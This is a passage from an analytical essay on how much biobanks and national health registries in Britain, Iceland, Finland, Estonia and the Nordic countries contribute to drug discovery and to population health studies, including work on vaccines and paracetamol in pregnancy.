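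This is encouraging for very large biobanks, since most of the variants they add have small effects. But relative success compares only drugs that companies have already chosen to test, so it doesn't measure the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug, which is far lower. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes known to cause Mendelian forms of the disease, but on only 1 of the 217 genes from GWASs before 2020 that had no Mendelian evidence, and on 2 of the 645 that larger studies have added since.

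Companies also have far more genetic leads than they use. Minikel and colleagues estimated that companies had tested in people only about 1% of the gene-disease pairs with genetic support, and that only 4.8% of the pairs then in trials had such support. Many of the untested genes would make poor targets, for instance because no known type of drug can reach the protein. Even so, companies already have thousands of leads, so a country that kept its own genetic findings secret would withhold only a few more.

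### What a higher success rate is worth

Suppose that supported programmes succeed 2.6 times as often as unsupported ones, and that companies raise the supported share of their programmes from 5% to 15%. If g is the supported share and s is the success rate of unsupported programmes, the overall success rate is:

s × (1 + 1.6g)

Suppose drug programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Raising their share from 5% to 15% would then increase the average success rate from 1.08 to 1.24 times the rate for unsupported programmes. This is an increase of about 15%, so a company that got 10 approvals from 100 programmes would get about 11.5. The gain is modest because 85% of the programmes would still have no genetic support. Raising the share from 5% to 50% would increase approvals by about two-thirds, if companies could find enough good targets. If genetic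 support made success only 1.5 times as likely, going from 5% to 15% would increase approvals by only about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that genetic support causes the higher success rate, so that a company can raise its own rate by picking targets with genetic support.

### How well the estimate holds up

The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* (2026) is a detailed critique by a writer who supports using genetics in drug development. Some of the errors it lists are simple mislabelling. The dataset includes an approved stroke drug that doesn't seem to exist, and it places the target of bempedoic acid, a cholesterol drug approved in 2020, in preclinical testing. The disease matching is also sometimes odd. Melanoma counts as similar to an adrenal gland tumour, but a heart attack isn't matched to acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes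 heart attacks.

The dataset also leaves out the direction of effect. If people get a disease because a gene isn't active enough, a drug that reduces its activity further should make them worse, but Minikel and colleagues would still count the genetics as support for the drug. They acknowledge this and explain that most of their sources don't record the direction.

A reader of The Codon replied that such errors would hide a real effect rather than create one. This is true of random errors, because mixing up supported and unsupported pairs makes the two groups look more alike, but it doesn't apply to duplicates. The target of statins appears as a success for three nearly identical cholesterol disorders, all with genetic support, so one success counts three times and raises the estimate. Duplicates among unsupported drugs would push the estimate the other way, and the net effect is unclear.

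Reverse causation is a more serious concern, because a successful drug may lead researchers to study its target and record more genetic evidence about it. Minikel and colleagues found that 18 of the 38 approved pairs with GWAS support and a known launch year gained that support only in or after the launch year. Companies can't have favoured those drugs because of genetic findings that didn't exist yet, which rules out one kind of bias. But it also means the study mostly shows that choosing drugs by genetics would have identified many of the successful ones, without showing that companies did better when they chose this way.

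*Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) came closer to testing this. The researchers, who worked at the drug company AbbVie, took the genetic evidence that an earlier study had compiled in 2013 and checked which drugs advanced over the next five years. Drugs with Mendelian support were more likely to advance from phase II to phase III, even after the researchers excluded targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. GWAS support did not predict progress over those five years, and the phase II estimate was negative. GWAS support did predict approval when the researchers used all the data and adjusted for differences between genes, and it was nearly as good as Mendelian evidence when the variant probably changed a protein.

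That result is unfavorable for national biobanks, which mostly produce GWAS evidence. Minikel and colleagues had many more GWAS results and found a clear benefit, but their study was retrospective.

The software that assigns GWAS signals to genes could also exaggerate the benefit, because its developers trained it partly on the targets of known drugs. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with choosing the gene nearest to the variant. The study covered 992 target-disease pairs in which the target lay near a GWAS signal for the disease, and adjusted for how often companies had pursued each target. The odds of approval were 3.8 times as high for the nearest gene as for other genes, and 3.4 times as high for the software's choice. Since the nearest-gene rule involves no training, training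 on known drug targets can't explain the whole effect. The result also suggests that the software adds little to the nearest-gene rule.

Other researchers have reproduced the main estimate. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, got 2.6 from the same drug data and 2.9 from a curated public source, but the estimate fell to about 1.5 when they pooled several public trial registries. Part of that fall comes from a higher baseline. Using one registry's broader list of diseases raised the share of pairs without genetic support that counted as approved from 14% to 36%. At that baseline, relative success could not exceed 2.8 even if every supported pair were approved. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to the baseline, fell only from 2.5 to 2.3. The low figure therefore seems to come largely from how the registries define success, although it shows how much the estimate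 depends on such choices.

Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, repeated the analysis with 100,526 public GWASs and found a relative success of 2.8. They counted 242 approved pairs with GWAS support, up from 189 in the 2024 study. Support from a variant that changes a protein was a much better sign than other GWAS support. When the gene also affected only a few areas of medicine, relative success was 4.8, perhaps because a drug acting on such a gene is less likely to have side effects elsewhere in the body. The public results came from national biobanks in Britain, Finland, Estonia and Japan, among others, so a company in any country could have done the same analysis.

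Supporters of genetics often quote a figure that is much weaker evidence. *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of targets approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have some genetic link to the disease or to a related trait. But almost any gene has a link to something if the definition is loose enough, and the figure doesn't show how many failed drugs also had such links.

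### A consumer database with more support than all public studies

The largest source of genetic support in these studies is a private company. *The impact on clinical success from the 23andMe cohort* (Wang, Karagounis and colleagues, 2024) used data from about 7.5 million 23andMe customers who had agreed to take part in research and had reported their own illnesses in online surveys. The researchers, all from 23andMe, matched the results to the same list of drug programmes and found genetic support for 1,021 pairs that had reached trials, compared with 632 from all the public GWASs they considered.

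Self-reported illness was good enough for this purpose. Relative success was 2.2 for pairs with support from 23andMe, almost the same as for pairs with support from public GWASs. Customers sometimes misremember a diagnosis, but a sample this large can make up for much of that error. The comparison of 1,021 with 632 probably favors the company somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used several methods to assign variants to genes in their own data but a single, stricter method for the public data.

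They also disagreed with Minikel and colleagues about which variants matter. Pairs supported by very rare variants, or by variants that at least doubled the odds of disease, were about four times as likely to succeed as unsupported pairs. Tsepilov and colleagues later found a similar advantage for rare variants but no clear advantage for those with large effects. The advantage for rare variants is an argument for very large cohorts.

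A country could respond to these results by building a bigger biobank, but 23andMe reached this size without linked medical records or a government programme. It did depend on UK Biobank to infer rare variants that its chips had not read. The reference set for this contained over 200,000 whole genomes, from both the company's own sequencing and UK Biobank.

### PCSK9 came from families and small cohorts

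PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower cholesterol, are the standard example of drugs that began with genetics. In 2003 researchers studying French families with very high inherited cholesterol traced the condition in some of them to overactive versions of the gene *PCSK9*. This suggested that disabling the gene might lower cholesterol, so researchers on the Dallas Heart Study, a cohort of several thousand people in Texas, looked at 128 participants with extremely low cholesterol, more than half of whom had African ancestry. In 2005 they reported variants that disabled the gene.

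Bešević and colleagues note that those variants occur in about 2% of African Americans and fewer than 0.1% of European Americans. A study of Europeans would have needed at least 20 times as many people to find as many carriers. Another American cohort, the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study, then showed that carriers had much less heart disease. Companies now knew which gene to target, that a drug should reduce its activity, and that people could live healthily with less of the protein.

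The first trial results for the PCSK9 inhibitors evolocumab and alirocumab appeared in 2012, and the FDA approved both drugs in 2015. *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D* calls the 12 years from gene to approval amazingly short, but adds that high prices and cheap older drugs have limited sales. No national biobank supplied the key evidence, and UK Biobank was still recruiting its first participants when the cohort studies came out.

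PCSK9 is also an unusually favourable case, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out. Other early successes began in similar ways, however. In 1996 researchers found that some people are resistant to HIV because they lack a working copy of the gene *CCR5*. Maraviroc, a drug that blocks the protein that gene encodes, followed in 2007. Targeted studies of unusual people can find large effects like these without half a million volunteers. Large biobanks are more useful when nobody knows which people to look for.

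### Drugs and decisions that used British cohort data

UK Biobank has helped researchers find new drug targets, though the drugs in the clearest examples are still in development. In 2018 a group of companies began to sequence the exomes of its participants. By 2021 researchers using these data and other cohorts had found that people with one disabled copy of the gene *GPR75* had a body mass index 1.8 points lower than others and were 54% less likely to be obese. Bešević and colleagues report that companies are now trying to make drugs that imitate this effect. According to Works in Progress, the sequencing project also led researchers to variants that protect against liver disease and glaucoma.

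UK Biobank data have also suggested new uses for existing drugs. In 2020 researchers combined GWAS results, some from UK Biobank, with data on proteins in the blood. They found more than 100 possible causal links between particular proteins and diseases or other health outcomes. One result suggested that urokinase, an existing drug, might treat inflammatory bowel disease, but a trial would be needed to show whether it works.

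A smaller British cohort helped with a drug that did reach patients. The American company Alnylam wanted to treat primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a rare disease that destroys the kidneys, by blocking an enzyme encoded by the gene *HAO1*. It needed to know whether people could safely live without the enzyme for decades. In Genes and Health, a study of British people of South Asian origin, researchers found a healthy woman with no working copy of the gene. The company had already chosen its target, but her health gave evidence of long-term safety that no short trial could provide. The FDA approved the drug, lumasiran, in 2020. Marriages between relatives are more common in the communities the cohort covers, so more people inherit two disabled copies of the same gene. By one estimate, only one person in 30 million would have this woman's combination in a population without such marriages.

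It is too early to judge UK Biobank by counting approved drugs. At the average pace that Minikel and colleagues cite, a drug for a target discovered in 2021 would enter its first trial in about 2034 and be approved in about 2042. Even at the pace of the PCSK9 drugs, approval would come in 2033.

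## What small populations reveal: Iceland, Finland and Estonia

Iceland, Finland and Estonia have fewer than eight million people between them, yet researchers there have found disease variants that a biobank in Britain or the United States would have had little chance of detecting. This is mainly because Icelanders and Finns are founder populations, which means they descend from few ancestors, and some variants that are rare elsewhere are common among them. Estonians probably share part of the Finns' ancestry. Other governments can't reproduce this ancestry by paying to recruit more volunteers.

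### How a few founders make a rare variant common

Suppose 1,000 people settle an isolated region, and one of them has a single copy of a variant found in only one of every 100,000 copies of the gene in their homeland. The settlers have 2,000 copies of the gene between them, so the variant's frequency among them is 0.05%, fifty times higher than at home. In such a small group, one or two large families can raise the frequency much further or eliminate the variant. Geneticists call this random process drift. If the population then grows quickly, drift weakens and the variant stays near the frequency it has reached. *FinnGen provides genetic insights from a well-phenotyped isolated population* (Kurki, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2023) dates Finland's population bottleneck to about 120 generations ago, with rapid growth afterwards.

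How common a variant is makes a great difference to a genetic study. Half a million people have a million copies of each gene, so a variant with a frequency of one in 100,000 would turn up in about 10 of them. In a country where its frequency was 0.5%, a study of 200,000 people would include about 2,000 carriers. If the variant had the same effect in both places, the smaller study would have a signal about 200 times as strong. The country where the variant is rare would need about 100 million volunteers to match it.

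However, drift eliminates many more rare variants than it makes common, so Finns have fewer rare variants overall. An earlier project compared the exomes of 3,000 Finns with those of 3,000 other Europeans. According to *National Genome Initiatives in Europe and the United Kingdom*, the Finns had fewer places in the genome where people differed, but more low-frequency variants that disable a gene, and almost twice as many cases where both copies of a gene were disabled. People with no working copy of a gene are valuable to drug companies, as the woman without *HAO1* was to Alnylam. But researchers can't choose which genes drift has affected, and a company interested in a particular gene may find nothing useful in Finland.

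Finnish doctors knew about the harmful effects of this history long before biobanks existed. They recognise 36 diseases that are more common in Finland than anywhere else. Most are recessive, so they usually require a faulty gene copy from each parent. One is a severe kidney disease that begins around birth. The *NPHS1* variant behind many cases has a frequency of 0.9% in Finland and 0.009% in most of the rest of Europe. FinnGen's founders hoped that the same history would also help researchers study common diseases such as diabetes and asthma, for which the value of founder populations was much less certain.

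### How deCODE inferred genomes it had not sequenced

The neurologist Kári Stefánsson founded deCODE in Reykjavik in 1996. Iceland had a fairly uniform population, detailed family trees and accessible health records. The family trees helped deCODE study far more people than it could afford to sequence.

For its best-known study, the company sequenced the whole genomes of 1,795 Icelanders. It had already genotyped 71,743 people with cheaper chips, which don't detect most rare variants. Two Icelanders who share a recent ancestor often share long stretches of DNA, and the common variants that the chips detect are enough to identify these stretches. If a sequenced person has a rare variant on such a stretch, a genotyped person with the same stretch probably has it too.

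The company then extended this to 296,496 relatives of the genotyped people. The child of someone with one copy of a variant has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and the genotypes of other relatives can make the estimate more precise. These probabilities are less informative than a blood test, but they let researchers use the medical histories of people who never gave a sample. In total, deCODE could study about 200 people for each one it sequenced. A country without good genealogies could copy the first step but would struggle to extend it to relatives who had not been genotyped.

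### A variant that protects against Alzheimer's disease

Jonsson and colleagues at deCODE, with scientists at the American company Genentech and elsewhere, searched these data for rare variants in *APP*, the gene for the protein from which the body makes amyloid beta. Amyloid beta is the main component of the plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers already knew that some *APP* variants cause the disease early in life, and in 2012 the team reported a variant that protects against it.

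The variant's frequency was 0.13% in people with Alzheimer's, 0.45% in the general population and 0.62% in people who had reached 85 without the disease, according to *Genomics and Functional Genomics of Alzheimer’s Disease*. *Identification of rare variants in Alzheimer’s disease* gives an odds ratio of 5.29 for elderly people without the disease compared with patients. Carriers without Alzheimer's also did better on cognitive tests in old age.

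The p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ was about ten times the usual genome-wide threshold, but a less strict threshold was reasonable because Jonsson and colleagues had looked in a gene with a known role in the disease. They also had laboratory evidence that cells with the variant produced 40% less amyloid beta, as Alzforum's *In Shout-Out for Community Studies, Vantaa Finds Protective Mutation* reports.

Researchers in Finland provided the first outside support within months. In the early 1990s, the Vantaa 85+ study had enrolled nearly everyone aged 85 or over in a city near Helsinki, and pathologists later examined many of their brains. The Finnish researchers tested DNA from 515 participants and found one carrier, a woman who had died at 104 with no sign of Alzheimer's in her brain. This fits the claim but is weak evidence for it, since some people without the variant also reach that age with healthy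 brains. The carrier rate of 0.19% was below the 0.5% that deCODE had reported for Finns, but finding one carrier is not surprising when a rate of 0.5% would predict only two or three among 515 people.

Researchers in larger countries could barely test the result. Sequencing studies of more than 4,300 white Americans and more than 11,000 Asians found no carriers of the variant, and later American studies found only isolated ones. A biobank in either population would therefore have been very unlikely to discover it. This is good evidence, perhaps the best deCODE has produced, that Iceland's population sped up a discovery.

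The *APP* variant has not yet led to a successful drug. It lies next to the place where an enzyme called BACE1 cuts the APP protein, and *Genetic Architecture of Cognitive Resilience in Alzheimer's Disease* explains that the variant makes this cut less efficient. Several companies tested drugs that block BACE1, but their large trials failed, and some patients' thinking became slightly worse. The drugs may have failed because the patients already had years of damage, whereas carriers of the variant make less amyloid throughout their lives. BACE1 also has other functions, which the drugs disrupt but the variant does not.

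Iceland's family trees gave deCODE no lead in finding the next Alzheimer's variant. In 2013 deCODE and an international team led from London separately reported, in the same issue of a medical journal, that a variant of *TREM2*, a gene active in immune cells, raises the risk of the disease. *Genetics of Alzheimer's Disease* puts the variant's frequency at 0.3% and its odds ratio at about 3. At that frequency, a few thousand patients and healthy people from ordinary populations were enough to detect it.

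### From bankruptcy to an obesity drug

Despite discoveries like these, deCODE lost money for years, and its early plan for a database of the whole country's health records ran into legal trouble. In 2009 it filed for bankruptcy. Investors bought its operations and kept the research going, and in 2012 Amgen acquired it for $415 million. It still operates in Reykjavik, where it stores DNA samples from nearly 200,000 Icelanders.

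Amgen may soon earn much more from deCODE than the $415 million it paid for the company. *Erfðarannsóknir á Íslendingum lykilatriði í þróun nýs megrunarlyfs* (Gunnarsson, 2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Icelandic data contributed to MariTide, an obesity drug in the final stage of trials. Part of the drug blocks the receptor for GIP, a hormone involved in regulating body weight. deCODE's scientists found signs in Icelanders' genetic data that people with less active GIP receptors tend to weigh less. Murielle Véniant-Ellison, who led the drug's development, said this gave her team important confirmation of its hypothesis. The Icelandic data therefore seem to have supported an idea that Amgen was already considering.

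Patients would inject MariTide monthly, rather than weekly like its potential competitors, Wegovy and Zepbound. It can't reach the market before 2028, and early trials raised questions about its effectiveness and digestive side effects. Thirty years after deCODE's founding, the drug that Amgen most clearly connects with Icelandic data is still experimental. If it succeeds, Iceland will have had decades of skilled research jobs, but an American company will receive the profits from a market that may exceed $120 billion a year.

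Amgen did not have exclusive knowledge of the target either. The 2021 study that linked *GPR75* to obesity, using exomes from Britain, the United States and Mexico, also found that people with rare variants of the GIP receptor gene tend to weigh less. The genetics also did not settle whether a drug should block the receptor, as MariTide does. Eli Lilly's Zepbound activates it, and people lose a lot of weight on Zepbound. A company could therefore develop a very good obesity drug without knowing anything about Icelanders' genes, as Eli Lilly did.

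### FinnGen's patients and its new variants

By September 2023, six years after it started, FinnGen had genotyped more than 500,000 people, close to 10% of Finland's population. FinnGen (2024) reports that about 315,000 of them were patients whose samples came from the health service. Others were blood donors or participants in older studies.

Recruiting in hospitals is efficient because the number of patients limits what a study of a disease can find. Kurki and colleagues found that 2.7% of FinnGen participants had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.2% in UK Biobank. With less than half as many people, FinnGen had roughly six times as many cases. It also had 5,562 people with schizophrenia, whom volunteer cohorts often fail to reach. But its participants are sicker than Finns in general. Type 2 diabetes affects 14.5% of them, compared with 8.2% in the national registers. This difference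 matters little for finding genetic variants but would mislead anyone using FinnGen to estimate how common diabetes is.

The project also saved money on sequencing. It tested participants with a chip designed for Finns, which covers about 700,000 variants, and inferred about 21 million using the whole genomes of only 8,700 people as a reference. Inference works for rarer variants in Finns than in a more mixed population because Finns share longer stretches of DNA.

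Kurki and colleagues tested what the Finnish data added by studying 15 diseases already examined in large GWASs. They analysed data from 224,737 FinnGen participants and combined the results with data from Estonia and UK Biobank. Of the 298 associations they found, 30 were new. The other 90% were already known, mostly from studies of less unusual populations, so Finland had no special advantage in finding most genetic causes of common disease.

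Nearly all the new associations involved variants that are uncommon in the rest of Europe. In the table below, "other Europeans" excludes Finns, Estonians and Swedes.

| Gene in or near which the variant lies | Effect of each copy | Finland | Estonia | Other Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TNRC18* | Triples the odds of inflammatory bowel disease | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| *ANGPTL7* | Lowers the odds of glaucoma by about 30% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.06% |
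| *MFGE8* | Lowers the odds of a heart attack by about 30% | 2.9% | 0.6% | Not found |
| *RFX6* | Triples the odds of type 2 diabetes | 0.15% | No data | Not found |

The most striking variant, in *TNRC18*, had a statistically stronger link with inflammatory bowel disease in FinnGen than any of the well-known genes for the disease. By the usual approximation, and with plenty of healthy people for comparison, a study would need about 420 Finnish patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the link, but about 37,000 patients in the rest of Europe. The variant raises the risk of several inflammatory diseases but lowers the risk of others, including type 1 diabetes, so a drug that countered its effect might cause new problems.

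Kurki and colleagues also tested whether variants that drift had made more common in Finland were unusually likely to affect health. This matters because their individual examples could have been chosen to flatter Finland. Among the low-frequency variants they linked to any of 1,932 diseases and other health outcomes, 57% were at least twice as common in Finland as elsewhere, compared with about 33% in random sets of variants with similar frequencies but no link to disease. Part of this gap must arise because variants are easier to detect where they are more common, which is the advantage FinnGen's founders hoped for.

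### Who could confirm the Finnish results

Kurki and colleagues checked their results against Estonian and British data before publishing. UK Biobank had no data on 20 of the 30 new associations, usually because the variants were too rare there. The Estonian Biobank was much more useful, with data on 24. Of these, 13 had a p-value below 0.05 in the Estonian data alone, including the link between *TNRC18* and bowel disease. Many of the others showed effects in the same direction but had too few carriers or patients to be conclusive.

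The six with no data from either country depend entirely on Finnish participants. One appears to multiply the odds of glaucoma by 136, but only three gene copies in 10,000 carry the variant. Such an extreme estimate from so few carriers may be much too high.

Finland therefore comes closer than Britain to having data that rivals can't replace. A foreign team without Finnish or Estonian partners could not have found several of these variants at any realistic cost. A Swedish team might be an exception, because many Finns moved to Sweden in the twentieth century.

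However, a company developing a drug usually needs to know about a gene rather than a particular variant of it. *Rare protein-altering variants in ANGPTL7 lower intraocular pressure and protect against glaucoma* analysed more than 514,000 people in Britain and Finland. In UK Biobank, the researchers found several rare variants of *ANGPTL7* that lower eye pressure and protect against glaucoma. In FinnGen, they found another protective variant that is more than 50 times as common in Finland as elsewhere. The Finnish variant strengthened the case for the gene as a drug target, but the British data alone already supported it.

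Finland has a more durable advantage in working out what its own variants do. For 16 of 27 distinct new signals, Kurki and colleagues found neither a likely change to a protein nor a known effect on gene activity. Most databases of gene activity include few Finns or Estonians, so they have little information about variants found mainly in these populations. To study Finland's variants in human tissue, researchers need samples from carriers, most of whom live in Finland. FinnGen's current phase, which runs until 2027, includes collecting such samples. It has already measured gene activity in more than 10 million immune-cell nuclei from 1,108 people.

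### What the companies' early access is worth

Thirteen drug companies, none of them Finnish, have put €150 million into FinnGen, according to the University of Helsinki's *Unique FinnGen data resource makes Finland an attractive partner*. Finland's public contribution was much smaller. Business Finland (2020), the state agency for funding innovation, offered up to €20 million.

In return, the companies help set the scientific goals and see the results before everyone else, usually by a little over a year. FinnGen's *Utnyttja resultaten* lists when each main release went to the partners and when it became public, with gaps of about 10 to 19 months. For example, the first release covering all 500,000 people reached the partners in September 2023 and the public in November 2024.

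The one-year embargo gives partners enough time to file a patent or start a laboratory project before competitors, but it is short compared with the average of 13 years between a genetic discovery and the first trial of a drug based on it. Once the embargo ends, anyone can download the summary statistics for free, and FinnGen had received more than 27,000 download requests by late 2024. Partners keep an advantage in analyses that require individual records, which outsiders must apply for separately.

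Finnish academics at participating institutions get access at the same time as the companies. In spring 2024, more than 640 of them could see the latest results, and 340 could work with individual-level data. FinnGen's *National impact* says that this helps them publish and win European research grants. The project also paid for sample collection in almost all Finnish biobanks and returned the genetic data to them, so Finland will keep a resource that foreign companies largely funded. That resource is a more solid gain than the "visibility and branding" that the same page lists first.

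So far Finland has gained mostly in research. The money from the companies is less than a tenth of the cost of developing a typical drug, and if one of them makes a successful drug from FinnGen data, most of the profit will go abroad. Aarno Palotie, the project's scientific director, hopes that companies will run more trials in Finland because they can invite people with particular variants. Although he has every reason to promote the project, he also says that no single project is a turning point for drug development, which depends on the growth of knowledge worldwide.

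Finnish biobanks have directly benefited some participants by telling them about serious risks, including a higher risk of breast cancer. FinnGen detected a harmful variant of *PALB2*, a breast cancer gene, that was absent from its reference data on other Europeans. Information about this variant is useful mainly to Finnish patients, so Finland gets most of the benefit even if it shares the information.

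### Estonia's attempt to use genetics in ordinary care

The Estonian government wanted its biobank to change medical care as well as research. *Advances in Genomic Discovery and Implications for Personalized Prevention and Medicine* describes a plan to offer care based on people's biology to everyone with basic health insurance. The biobank had 52,000 participants in 2015, about 4% of the population (Leitsalu, Alavere and colleagues, 2015, *Linking a Population Biobank with National Health Registries*), and has since grown about fourfold. Participants can see their own genetic data, and the biobank is allowed to contact them again and update their medical histories from national records.

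These arrangements are useful because a genetic result can help a participant only if someone is allowed to pass it on. They also make trials cheaper, because researchers can pick out people at high genetic risk from data they already have, invite them, and follow them through existing records. Without a biobank, they would first have to genotype many people to find the same group.

The main tool is the polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease. Puusepp, Põld and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a risk prediction algorithm for high-risk populations*, combined such a score with traditional risk factors to predict heart disease and strokes. They used data on 128,209 Estonian participants who had no cardiovascular disease when they joined.

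Better prediction does not necessarily improve health. A doctor may already have prescribed a statin to a patient with high cholesterol and high blood pressure, regardless of the genetic score. Other patients may learn that their risk is high and do nothing about it. A score is most likely to help people whose genes put them at high risk that the usual measures miss, provided that they accept treatment and it works.

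Estonian researchers are now testing the use of polygenic risk to guide statin treatment in EE-PRS, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice. Voit, Elken and colleagues published the protocol, *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention*, only in May 2026, so the trial cannot yet show whether patients benefit.

Estonia has a large biobank, linked records and a supportive government, but it has still been slow to bring genetic findings into medical practice. In *An epidemiological perspective of personalized medicine*, Milani, Leitsalu and Metspalu (2015) wrote that the delay in using such findings was mainly due to insufficient evidence that they were valid and useful in care. Eleven years later, Estonia was still setting up a trial to supply some of that evidence.

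If the trial succeeds, Estonian patients could benefit sooner than patients in most other countries, because a fifth of Estonia's adults would not need a new genetic test. But statins are cheap and widely available, and other countries could adopt the same approach once they had genotyped their own patients.

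## How Nordic registries answer questions about whole populations

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have decades of official health records on every resident, a resource that doesn't depend on unusual ancestry or stored blood. Researchers use these registries more to check whether a medicine, vaccine or infection causes a disease than to find disease genes. The registries are most useful when the disease is so rare, or takes so long to appear, that a trial or volunteer cohort would include too few cases.

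### How the records fit together

Finland and Norway link their records through personal identity numbers, as Denmark and Sweden do. Finland introduced its numbers in 1964, according to *Cohort Profile*, a paper on survivors of childhood cancer, and Norway did so the same year. People have to give the number whenever they use the health service or buy prescription drugs, according to *Dapagliflozin is associated with lower risk of cardiovascular events and all‐cause mortality*, a study of diabetes drugs in three Nordic countries.

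The records are nearly complete because the law requires doctors to report. Norwegian hospitals, laboratories and GPs have had to report every new cancer since 1953, and *Patient and tumour characteristics associated with inclusion in Cancer patient pathways* puts the completeness of the country's cancer registry at 98.8%. Three times a year, staff compare it with the hospital registry to find unreported cases. They also check the population register every month for deaths and emigrations, so that people who have moved abroad aren't counted as having stayed healthy.

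The medical records do not go back as far as the identity numbers. Sweden's patient register began in 1964 with public hospitals in a few counties. It covered hospital stays nationwide only from 1987 and psychiatric outpatients from 2001, according to *Neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders in females with Turner syndrome*. Norway's patient registry dates from 1997 but has identified individual patients only since 2008, as *Validation of the multiple sclerosis diagnosis in the Norwegian Patient Registry* notes. A researcher who overlooked these dates could mistake a change in reporting rules for a rise in disease. Still, the records cover enough years that researchers have used Danish ones to test AI models that predict disease.

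Sweden's Multi-Generation Register also connects people born since 1932 to their parents, so researchers can identify and compare siblings. *Maternal smoking during pregnancy and type 1 diabetes in the offspring* linked this register to six others covering births, work and income, hospital care, diabetes, prescriptions and the population as a whole.

A Swedish team that wants to use these files applies to the national ethics authority, which normally has 60 days to decide on a complete application. The team then asks the agencies for the variables it needs, and a government agency merges the files and replaces the identity numbers with codes. Extracting and merging the data can take several more months. For *Psychiatric comorbidity and risk of premature mortality and suicide*, the agency destroyed the key linking the codes to the identity numbers right after merging the data. The researchers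 did not need each patient's consent for that study. In other studies, Statistics Sweden keeps the key, but researchers cannot see it.

Working across borders adds steps. The researchers who studied diabetes drugs needed separate approvals in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and analysed each country's data separately. The Nordic registries are several national systems with similar designs, so a researcher cannot search them all at once.

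### Vaccines and rare diseases

In 1998 a British report on 12 children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. The journal later retracted it, and *Vaccine Myth-Buster* describes how the report's lead author had taken money from a law firm with links to the children. With only 12 children and no comparison group, the report could not have shown whether the vaccine causes autism. In 2002 researchers in Denmark used records on more than half a million children to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and found no increase in autism.

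Hviid and colleagues at Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public health institute, published a larger study in 2019. They followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010 and linked their vaccination records to later psychiatric diagnoses. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02), so even a small increase in risk is unlikely. They also found no increase among children who had a brother or sister with autism, who might be expected to be more vulnerable.

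Hviid and colleagues needed data on the whole country because about 95% of the children were vaccinated and only 1% had autism. A cohort of 10,000 would have included about 500 unvaccinated children, of whom perhaps five would have had an autism diagnosis, too few for a useful comparison.

Andersson and colleagues, also at Statens Serum Institut, used the same approach in 2025 to study aluminium, which manufacturers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response. They looked for 50 autoimmune, allergic and neurodevelopmental conditions in 1.2 million children born between 1997 and 2018. Almost every child had received some aluminium, so they compared children who had received more by the age of two with those who had received less. The amounts varied because the vaccination schedule changed and products differed. For each extra milligram, the hazard ratio was 0.98 for autoimmune conditions,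 0.99 for allergic ones and 0.93 for neurodevelopmental ones.

The last of these had a confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.97, which taken literally would mean that aluminium protects children against autism and ADHD. That is hard to believe, and a more likely explanation is that children who miss some vaccines differ from others in ways the registries don't record. The result is still good evidence against a large harm, but it suggests that estimates this close to 1 can be off by several percent even with a million children.

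In *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Children*, Scott (2025) notes a public debate about the study's secondary analyses. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, demanded that the journal retract the study, and the journal refused. Some isolated warning signs were to be expected, because even if aluminium affected none of the 50 conditions, two or three of the 95% confidence intervals would exclude "no effect" by chance. Statens Serum Institut's *Large Danish Study* quotes Hviid calling such research "a bulwark against the politicization of health science". The study was still drawn into politics, but it gave doctors a much better answer than they had before.

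The Swedish study of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, found a large benefit. Trials had already shown that the vaccine prevents precancerous changes in the cervix, but cancer itself takes years to develop and is rare in young women. The study, published by Lei and colleagues in 2020, followed almost 1.7 million girls and women aged 10 to 30 between 2006 and 2017. Cervical cancer developed in 19 of the 527,871 who had received the vaccine and in 538 of the others.

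Vaccinated women may also be richer or healthier than other women, so Lei and colleagues used links between mothers and daughters to adjust for the parents' education and income and the mother's medical history. After these adjustments, the cancer rate was 63% lower among vaccinated women, and 88% lower among those vaccinated before age 17. The age pattern makes sense if the vaccine is responsible, because it prevents new infections but does not clear existing ones. Hidden differences between the groups are also much less likely to explain an effect this large than a hazard ratio of 0.93.

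Without the Swedish study, the world would have learned much the same thing about a year later. In November 2021, 13 months after it was published, researchers in England reported that cervical cancer rates were 87% lower among women whom the health service had offered the vaccine at age 12 or 13. They compared cancer registrations in generations with and without the vaccination programme, and did not link individual women's vaccinations to their cancers.

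### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the United States) is one of the drugs pregnant women use most. Several studies had found slightly more autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) among children whose mothers took it. But women take it for pain, fever and infection, some of which may affect the fetus. Women with ADHD traits may also take it more often, and their children inherit some of the same genes. Epidemiologists call it confounding when another factor influences both the exposure and the outcome.

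In 2024 Ahlqvist and colleagues examined whether paracetamol use in pregnancy was linked to autism, ADHD and intellectual disability in 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. Midwives had asked the mothers about their medicines from the eighth to tenth week of pregnancy onwards, and the researchers could add prescription records from 2005. They counted 7.5% of the children as exposed and searched hospital and specialist records for diagnoses up to the end of 2021.

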